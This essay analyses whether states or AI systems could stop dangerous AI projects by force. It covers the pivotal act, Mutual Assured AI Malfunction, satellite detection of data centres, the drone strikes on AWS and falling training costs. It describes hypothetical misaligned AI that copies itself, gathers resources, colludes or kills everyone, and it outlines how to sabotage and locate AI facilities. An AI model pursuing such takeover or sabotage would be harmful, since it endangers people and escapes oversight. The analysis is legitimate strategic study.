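# Whether dangerous AI projects can still be stopped by force as the ability to build them spreads

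## What preemption against an AI project means

Preemption against an AI project is the use of coercion to stop the project before it produces a dangerous system. For example, a government may order a company to switch off its computers and then seize them, an intelligence service may sabotage a foreign project remotely, or an air force may bomb the building that houses a project. Voluntary pauses and unenforced treaties are not preemption, because the people who run a project can ignore them.

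Strategists distinguish preemption, which means striking first because the enemy is about to strike, from prevention, which means fighting now because the enemy will be stronger later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and colleagues, gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the archetype of preemption and Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility as a classic case of prevention. Most of what people propose against AI projects resembles the Osirak raid, because the target is a facility that may some day produce something dangerous and no attack is imminent. Writers on AI use "preemption" for both. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one, as RAND notes. A state that bombed a foreign data centre on the basis of a forecast would therefore have a weak legal case.

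The same study reduces the decision to two quantities: how certain it is that the enemy will attack, and how much striking first would help. People who favour preemption against AI projects put the benefit of striking first near its maximum, because they expect a successful dangerous project to leave nobody able to respond. Certainty is harder to establish, because no one has yet seen an AI system that could overpower the rest of the world. A government deciding whether to strike would have to rely on a prediction of what a future system could do.

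### What there is to stop

A current AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training. They run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The calculations run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, and training the largest models takes many thousands of them working together. The most capable systems at a given time are called the frontier.

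Training a frontier AI model requires an expensive computing facility with a fixed location and an electricity supply. The training produces a file of weights, which costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. An actor can therefore become a builder of a dangerous system either by training one or by obtaining a copy and running it. Bombing the facility stops the training there, but it doesn't stop people from running copies of the weights that are already elsewhere.

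### Who would act, and against whom

States are the obvious actors because they already have courts, spies and armed forces. A government can stop a project within its borders by law, and can use sabotage or attack against one abroad. A coalition could do the same with more reach and a better claim to legitimacy. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers threaten to attack each other's projects to enforce limits on AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects this scheme in favour of mutual restraint.

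States probably would not go that far. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios for a preventive war over AI and judges the probability low in absolute terms. The paper considers such a war more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than when it wants to keep a rival from gaining one. If this is right, the state most tempted to attack is the one already ahead, and its rivals will have trouble telling whether it is acting out of concern for safety or to secure its dominance.

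A company has no lawful power to coerce anyone, so it could stop a rival project by force only by persuading a government to act or by using an AI system under its control. An aligned AI system, one that pursues the aims its developers intend, might find and disable rival projects in ways that no human agency could, whether for a company or a state.

The target may be a rival's training project, attacked for fear of what the rival will do with an obedient system. It may be a careless developer who means no harm but is about to produce a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Or it may be a misaligned system that is already running. This last case fits the definition of preemption less well because the dangerous system already exists, and action can preempt only its next step, such as copying itself to other machines or acquiring money and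 equipment.

### The pivotal act

The best-known reason for wanting preemption comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, would kill everyone if it were capable enough and misaligned, and that nobody would get a second try. He then argues that the ways around this problem would fail.

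Yudkowsky argues that the leading developer cannot remove the danger by declining to build a system able to destroy the world. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so he says that five others will have that ability two years after the leader does. If all the powerful actors abstained together, they would only delay the danger, because weaker and weaker actors would keep gaining the ability unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Building something too weak to be dangerous would not help either, in his view, because everyone else could still build the strong version. He gives the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

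Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the remaining option is a pivotal act, a single large action, taken by whoever first controls a very capable aligned AI, that prevents others from building an unaligned one. His standing example is "burn all GPUs", which he does not recommend. He chose it because it mildly overestimates the power the real act would take, and because he expects every real candidate to stay outside respectable discussion. He also denies that a weak AI would be enough, since people could already carry out any act easy enough for a weak, safe system, and nobody has found one that would work. A system strong enough to perform the act is also strong enough to cause the catastrophe the act is meant to prevent, so its developer must already have solved alignment, and must have done so before others caught up.

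The dates in this argument are guesses. In one essay, Yudkowsky puts the gap between the first builder and the next at anywhere from six months to three years, and he derives none of these figures. The claim that the ability to build such AI will spread has better support. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes a "critical period", usually short, between when a large investor develops a capability and when many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it.

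The claim that preemption requires a superhuman AI is more doubtful. Yudkowsky has in mind a developer whose main source of power is its model, whereas a government can send police to close a data centre. But a government cannot use ordinary means to reach every data centre on Earth, including those of nuclear-armed rivals, and keep doing so as dangerous projects come to need fewer chips. The extent to which preemption requires extraordinary means therefore depends on how many projects there are and where they are located.

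### When striking first would be necessary

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre accepts most of Yudkowsky's outlook and asks what makes it necessary to act first. Tyre starts with a scenario from *AGI Ruin* in which a superintelligent system emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and gets an unwitting person to mix the proteins that come back, producing microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Tyre thinks three features of this scenario matter.

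One assumption behind the case for preemption is that an attack with the tiny machines would beat any available defence. If defences were as easy to build as the machines, building defences would make at least as much sense as striking.

Another is that a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in resources. Tyre's illustration is an air battle between two AI systems that each command a fleet of drones, one system with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150. How many extra drones does the less intelligent system need to match the other? If a few are enough, humans and weaker AI systems are in less immediate danger, because they start with control of most of the world's resources. If no realistic number is enough, anyone who faces a slightly smarter opponent will lose.

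The weapon in the scenario also costs only a few hundred dollars. Governments have some chance of enforcing a ban on an expensive, conspicuous weapon. But if people can make a weapon cheaply in private, Tyre sees no remedy except to strike before anyone develops it.

Preemption is necessary if conflict between powerful AI systems comes to rely on a technology that both favours the attacker or the smarter side and can be developed and deployed cheaply or quietly. Otherwise, Tyre thinks a large number of fairly well aligned AI systems could defend the world even against the strongest single system, as long as that system is not far ahead of the next best and the defenders do not collude with it.

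Tyre expects the condition to hold because an aggressor can choose to attack the weakest front. The defender therefore has to hold every front, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Each new generation of AI would also bring new technologies, so a balance that favoured defenders might last only months.

A reader of the essay objected that few weapons in history have given the attacker so decisive an advantage, and that Russia, free to choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine, still failed to crush it. Tyre admits to being unsure, but replies that aggressors usually want to take something rather than annihilate its owners (for annihilation, Russia's nuclear weapons would suffice), and that hopelessly lopsided wars tend not to happen and so leave no record. That is a fair answer about wars of annihilation, but it depends heavily on whether AI systems would fight such wars, and Tyre's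 "yes" to that question is tentative. Another reader suggested intervening later, after a new system shows whether it is hostile but before it has the resources to do much harm. This would replace a forecast with evidence, provided the system shows whether it is hostile that early.

Tyre's condition about cost concerns the weapon, which is separate from the cost of the AI system that designs it. Whether preemption could work depends on both. If the weapon is expensive, governments can try to ban it and have less need to stop AI projects. If the weapon is cheap and the AI system is expensive, preemption is both needed and possible, because only a few large plants can produce the system. If both are cheap, preemption is needed most, but there are hardly any targets to strike.

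As dangerous AI systems become cheaper to build, more people might build one, which strengthens the case for stopping them but also leaves enforcers with more targets to find. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs give more actors a private incentive to acquire a capability, until the burden of enforcement may exceed what a control regime can sustain. The window for preemption is the period when people have recognised the dangerous capability and the projects able to build it are still few and findable enough to stop.

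### Uranium and cryptography

Most writers use nuclear weapons as the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw on it. The comparison appeals because control of nuclear weapons has more or less held. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* counts nine states with nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, some eighty years after the first bomb.

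Part of the explanation is physical. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which behaves in nearly the same way. Separating the two is so difficult and expensive that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to making weapons-usable uranium. Making plutonium instead requires a reactor and a plant to reprocess the spent fuel. Either way, a state has to build something large, which other states can look for and, as at Osirak, destroy. Tyre observes that if an electric current, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, the world would have had very little hope of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

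Advanced chips are AI's counterpart to enriched uranium. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. But the article also notes that AI programmes do not divide sharply into civil and military, as nuclear programmes do. An inspector can measure how far an enrichment plant has enriched its uranium, but cannot tell from looking at racks of chips in a data centre whether they are training a translation service or a dangerous system.

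Kahn and Horowitz add in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that trained models are software, and that companies have commercial reasons to make them widely available. They also note that the strategic value of AI comes in degrees, whereas a state either has a bomb or lacks one, and that better algorithms can raise performance without more chips. This last difference may weaken the comparison with nuclear weapons the most, because physics sets a rough minimum for the fissile material in a bomb, while nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute that a dangerous AI system requires.

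Felix Choussat, who has written a series of essays on the falling price of weapons-capable AI, prefers to compare it with cryptography. Governments held a near-monopoly on cryptography for decades because the equipment cost so much. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 for each of its codebreaking machines, roughly $1 million in today's money, and later mainframe computers cost millions. In the late 1970s academic researchers published methods that government cryptographers had already discovered in secret, including RSA, an encryption method that still protects much of the internet.

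Publication did not end state control at once. For more than ten years the knowledge was public and the price of hardware alone held the technology back, because ordinary consumers had no computer powerful enough to run RSA until the early 1990s. Then personal computers became fast enough, people spread encryption programs across borders over the internet despite export rules, and by about 2000 the attempt at control had collapsed.

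The comparison with cryptography shows how control can fail, but it is a poor guide to how much harm follows. Cryptography mostly protects people, so the agencies' failure to control it did little harm and a great deal of good. Governments fought its spread with export rules and lawsuits, and none thought it worth a bombing raid, so the episode doesn't show what a determined state could do by force. A competent programmer can also write an encryption program from a published description and run it on one machine, which is not true of a frontier model. While such a model is in training, it resembles uranium because it depends on a scarce input and a large facility, but once the weights are out, it resembles RSA because it can be copied.

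### The argument in numbered steps

The following argument combines the case for preemption with the difficulty it faces. Steps 5, 8 and 9 are conclusions, and the others are premises that someone could reject.

1. Builders will at some point be able to produce an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, either by pursuing aims that nobody intended or by obeying someone who wants one.
2. Once such a system is at work, defence against it will fail, because conflict favours the attacker or the smarter side and the means of attack are cheap or quiet.
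3. The first builder will not stay the only one. Others will follow within months or a few years, and at least one of them will be careless or hostile.
4. Persuasion and voluntary agreement will not hold all of them back.
5. Therefore someone must stop the dangerous projects by coercion before they succeed (from 1 to 4).
6. Coercion can succeed only while builders are few, while someone can find their projects, and while a project that has lost its equipment takes a long time to rebuild.
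7. Falling training costs, the open release of weights, imitation of stronger models and theft all add builders and make them harder to find.
8. Therefore preemption is possible only during a window, and the window closes (from 6 and 7).
9. Therefore anyone who accepts steps 5 and 8 has to act before the window closes, slow the spread so that it stays open longer, or give up on preemption and prepare for a world with many builders.

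## What makes an AI project possible to stop

Anyone who wants to stop an AI project by force has to find it, reach it, disable it and keep its owners from rebuilding it. The attempt fails if any one of these steps fails. For example, a government might know exactly where a rival trains its models but be unable to act there, or it might wreck a data centre whose owner then moves the work elsewhere within a week.

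### Finding the project

Frontier projects are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to compile *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest site in its November edition is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon built it for the AI company Anthropic, and it has about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing hardware, compared with the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch's directory has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, from 946 MW to 1,246 MW, which puts it first. These estimates are too imprecise to settle the order of the top sites, since Epoch expects only about four-fifths of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

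The five sites below are the largest by power, according to Epoch AI. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing hardware (MW) | Capacity (thousand H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 |
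| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

Together these five have 28 per cent of the 15.7 gigawatts (GW) that Epoch counts across 99 sites. The largest sites are also becoming easier to notice. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts recognise AI data centres in satellite images. Modern ones give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside, near rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. When the analysts read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

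The method also works in China, where outsiders have fewer documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building, from land clearing in October 2023 to the start of operations in a third building in August 2026.

Even so, Epoch estimates that its directory covers only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch deliberately leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, which accounts for part of the shortfall. The rest comes from smaller sites, especially those under 100 MW, and from buildings with no obvious cooling equipment outside. An intelligence service can presumably find more, because it has informants and intercepted communications as well as satellites.

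A data centre is easier to find than a particular project running inside it. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity, and the contracts are often secret. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, for example, although SpaceXAI owns it. One data centre can also run jobs for many customers at once. An enforcer with a complete map of the world's data centres would still need spies, inspectors or cooperative employees to learn which housed a dangerous training run. And if a dangerous system ever took less than 100 MW to train, a great many buildings could house the training run.

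### Reaching it

Most of the sites that Epoch tracks are in the United States, including all five in the table, and a few companies own the largest. The US government could therefore act against most of the known frontier sites through its own courts and police, if it had the legal authority and the will to use it.

No other government is in that position. China would have to act inside a nuclear-armed country whose economy and armed forces use the same computing infrastructure. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attack limited to the largest sites, the five in the table, would leave 72 per cent of the tracked power capacity untouched.

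Sabotage over a network avoids some of these obstacles. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with all current practice. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) describes security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which leaves them open to sabotage by a capable state. Better security would remove this access, and the laboratories have good reason to improve theirs, because the same weaknesses let thieves copy their models' weights.

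Some future projects may be easier to reach. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that these could place some of America's most important strategic assets in a volatile region. Iran attacked data centres in the region less than a year after the announcement.

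### Disabling it

On 1 March 2026, during the US war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services. The company said that drones had "directly struck" two of them, in the UAE, and that another had landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply.

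AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones" so that customers can keep running when one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the UAE region went offline, more than many customers had planned for. Jeremy Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) lists banking and payments among the affected services. The Uptime Institute, cited by Tom's Hardware, says this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale.

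The attacks showed that drones can put a commercial data centre out of service, and that spreading a service over several nearby buildings gives limited protection when an enemy attacks more than one. An unsigned summary, *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*, says that Amazon's services in the affected regions were still disrupted on 11 March, ten days after the attacks.

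Iran's strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE show that force can disrupt cloud services, but they are much weaker evidence that it can stop an AI project. The reports mention no training run at any of the three sites. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude model, but that the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. A bank loses service as soon as its servers fail, but a training project can survive the loss of its building because developers regularly save copies of the partly trained weights and can load the latest copy onto chips elsewhere.

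Iran's targets were also nearby, in small countries without nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war with the United States. A state that attacked a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia in peacetime would start a war with a nuclear power.

A government can disable a project on its own territory much more thoroughly than a drone strike can. It can seize the chips, stored weights and records together, and forbid the staff to resume work. Its main difficulty is any copies of the weights already abroad.

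### Keeping it from being rebuilt

Rebuilding a damaged programme, which strategists call reconstitution, would be slow for a project that has lost its only data centre. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports, using Epoch's data, that large sites begin operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction starts. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years each. In Epoch's cost model, a data centre costs $38 billion per GW of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, replacing New Carlisle at its present size would cost about $39 billion.

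But a large AI company has, or can rent, more than one data centre. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, now has about 1.5 million, less than a tenth of the total. A company that lost such a site could take chips away from its paying customers and continue more slowly. To impose the full construction delay, an enforcer would have to close the company's other sites and the rental market too.

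Chips are the hardest part of an AI project to replace. Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips covers only five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Four are American, and Huawei, the Chinese one, is far behind. An Epoch AI report estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary high-bandwidth memory as China produces for it in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A project that lost its chips and could not buy American ones would therefore have trouble replacing them. Stockpiles, new suppliers, or training methods that work on fewer or older chips would all make it easier for a project to recover from such a loss.

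None of these measures can erase what the engineers know. A team that has already trained a frontier model knows which approaches failed, and researchers elsewhere keep publishing better methods while the team waits for new equipment. Its second attempt should therefore need less computing power than the first.

### How the odds fall as projects multiply

If an enforcer has a 0.9 probability of stopping any given project, and each outcome is independent of the others, the chance of stopping all N projects is 0.9^N. This is 0.73 for three projects, 0.35 for ten and 0.04 for thirty.

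A 0.9 probability of stopping any one project is a generous assumption. The enforcer has to find the project, reach it, disable it and prevent its rebuilding, and would need to succeed at each step with a probability of about 0.974. If the probability were 0.9 at each step, it would stop a given project only 66 per cent of the time, and all of three projects 28 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of thirty projects, it could fail against a single project no more than about once in 285 attempts.

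The calculation matters most to people who think, as Yudkowsky does, that a single project left unstopped could kill everyone. For a smaller danger, such as a model that helps criminals break into banks, stopping 27 of 30 projects would be a considerable success.

The result changes if all the projects depend on one company for their chips. Suppose a single action against that supplier has a 0.9 chance of stopping every project, whether there are three or thirty. With thirty projects, the average number that escape is still three, but now all thirty escape together one time in ten. If the enforcer instead acts against the thirty separately, with a 0.9 chance of stopping each, at least one escapes 96 per cent of the time. Someone who fears even a single escape should much prefer to act through the supplier.

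Cutting off the supply of new chips can stop a project that still has to expand, but not one that already has enough chips. It therefore becomes less useful as projects stop needing the supplier. The odds of stopping every project also worsen if the first attack warns the others to hide or disperse.

In the calculations so far, a stopped project stays stopped. If each action only delays a project, the enforcer has to keep acting. For example, if each success delays a project by two years, an enforcer that wants to hold back every project for ten years has to succeed against each one five times.

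| Number of projects | Chance of stopping all once, separately | Chance of stopping all once, through a shared supplier | Chance of stopping all five times, separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.90 | less than 0.001 |

Even when attempts to stop a project go through a shared supplier, the probability that five in a row succeed is only 0.59. A delay can still be worthwhile if people use it, for example to solve alignment or build defences. But anyone proposing a policy of repeated short delays needs to explain what will be different when they end.

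### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the fullest proposal that relies on these conditions, a scheme of mutual threats between great powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

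The argument begins with one state racing alone towards superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state loses control of the system, its rivals may not survive, and if it keeps control, it may become strong enough to dominate them completely. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, by covert sabotage if possible and by physical attack if necessary. Because each state knows this about the others, none will dare to openly seek a monopoly, according to the paper.

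MAIM works by disabling a project in advance, rather than by retaliating after an attack as MAD does. Hendrycks and Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, conclude that MAIM therefore does not require states to have weapons that can survive a first strike. They also conclude that the victim does not need to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent whoever is responsible.

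The proposal includes measures to keep the threat from turning into a war. States would start with mild sabotage and escalate in steps, each serving as a warning. They would discuss which activities they consider intolerable, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually accept inspections. The paper has separate nonproliferation proposals for terrorists and other small actors.

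Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible, for reasons that largely overlap with the four requirements. Frontier training needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and a state that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind in the race. N is also small under MAIM, because it concerns a few great powers, although the United States alone has several frontier companies, each of which may count as a separate project.

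### The objections and the reply

Some of MAIM's critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. If so, it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage and reply that a state that tries must spend heavily on protecting its project and reveals its hostile intentions. They add that the threat can steer states away from the riskiest methods even when it does not stop their projects. This answers part of the objection, but if success would bring lasting dominance, a state might accept all this for a one-in-ten chance of escaping sabotage.

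The threat also requires each side to know what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will watch chips and data centres, while the decisive advance may come from a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than American frontier models, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing programme, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and attack.

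Arnold adds that progress may be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, that it will happen in many laboratories at once, and that spying on a rival's progress can also be a way to steal its methods. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and other forms of verification, which they describe as promising but at an early stage. Until those methods work, MAIM depends on espionage, and therefore on laboratories insecure enough for rivals to spy on. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would also make the weights easier to steal.

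Another dispute concerns red lines, the points at which a state would attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and build their own successors. Delaney objects that automation comes by degrees, and that the leading state could add computing capacity gradually so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, with no obvious moment to strike. David Abecassis objects instead that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

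Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Abecassis that most projections allow months or years, and to the others that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Delaney similarly says that Russia is more careful with its aircraft because it does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. In both examples, though, the defender can tell at once that something has happened. Outsiders cannot easily see how much of a laboratory's research AI systems are doing, so the value of a vague red line around AI research depends on how good the defender's intelligence is.

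Uncertainty about the rival's progress also makes escalation harder to control. The RAND critics think each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how a crisis might unfold, with each government suspecting that the other is about to attack its project, knowing that the other suspects the same, and concluding that it had better attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger, and argue that gradual escalation and agreed rules would reduce it. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. It is less clear whether a declared policy of sabotage would make states calmer, because that depends on a series of escalating warnings that no two states have yet tried.

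In a review of the whole debate, Delaney estimates the chance that Chinese action would slow an American project. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. He multiplies these to get about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes that delay, whether or not the United States backs down, so by his own definitions the chance is about 42 per cent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and six months is a short delay. If sabotage alone had to hold back a single project for ten years, six months at a time, it would have to succeed twenty times in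 a row. If each attempt had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of all twenty succeeding would be 12 per cent.

The most practical objection is that the targets can move. Delaney notes that the United States might respond to attacks by moving its data centres underground or by using distributed training, which splits one training run among several sites. He also gives the counterargument that computing is very centralised today, and dispersing it would take time and money, perhaps enough for China to catch up.

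RAND's analysts want governments to protect AI projects from attack. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that no rival could expect a first strike to work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise argue for making the AI industry resilient to attack, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. MAIM's supporters see the same measures as destabilising, because rivals could no longer stop a protected project. If governments follow RAND's advice, the largest projects could become very hard to stop by force while they are still few and expensive.

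## How falling training costs add new builders

Falling training costs make an enforcer's job harder by adding new projects, whereas hiding and hardening protect existing ones. An enforcer who could probably stop every project if there were three would very likely miss at least one if there were thirty. How soon the number grows that much depends largely on how fast the cost of training a dangerous system falls, and on whether the system is still dangerous by the time many people can afford to train it.

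### The access effect and the performance effect

Training a program to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) begins with this example and builds a simple model of how capabilities spread. It also cites GPT-3, a language model that cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

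Training costs fall partly because chips improve. The number of calculations a dollar buys on the GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms also improve, so developers need fewer calculations to get the same result. In image recognition, researchers halved the number needed about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Pilz and colleagues write the performance p of a model as

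p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the developer's spending on training compute, f_h converts money into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance therefore takes less money each year, which brings it within reach of more actors. This is the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, for the largest spender as well as for everyone else. This is the performance effect.

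Suppose a dangerous capability, X, appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. The largest investor reaches that level first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually a private individual does too. But by the time the company has X, the largest investor may already have a more dangerous capability, Y.

The basic model assumes that every actor's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. The largest developers have raised their budgets much faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, both of which slow followers down. OpenAI, for example, published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. But an actor who downloads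 or steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it.

### How long a smaller actor has to wait

Suppose a capability costs C₀ to train when it first appears, and the cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it costs C₀/g^t. An actor with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(g) years.

The table applies this formula to four published estimates of how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The last column also includes the effect of cheaper chips, assuming their price performance keeps doubling every two years.

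| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | Wait if the budget is 10 times too small (years) | 100 times too small | 1,000 times too small | 1,000 times too small, with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

For example, if a dangerous model first costs $1 billion to train and g is 6, an actor with $100 million can train it after 1.3 years and an actor with $1 million after 3.9 years. Each tenfold drop in budget adds 1.3 years to the wait, but each drop probably adds far more actors than the one before, because many more organisations can find $1 million than $1 billion. The number of possible builders would then rise slowly at first and very steeply later.

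The formula includes only the cost of computing. Pilz and colleagues note that a large training run is also a difficult engineering problem, so an actor with enough money may still lack the people to carry it out.

The projects also become harder to find. Suppose the first dangerous training run fills a site with 1,000 MW of computing power, about the size of New Carlisle. If g is 6, then after 1.3 years a 100 MW site with the same chips could complete an equivalent run in the same time. Epoch AI's satellite survey misses many sites below that size. This tenfold drop would take about two years if g is 3 and less than seven months if g is 60. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more computing capacity over time or begin by monitoring a great deal of it. The paper adds that AI systems may take over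 much of the research that improves algorithms, which could make the computing power needed fall even faster.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper from a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The team started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its size and the amount of data it trains on. They adjusted the equation so that each unit of size and data counts for more each year, then fitted it to models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later phase in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems, and which has since become much more important.

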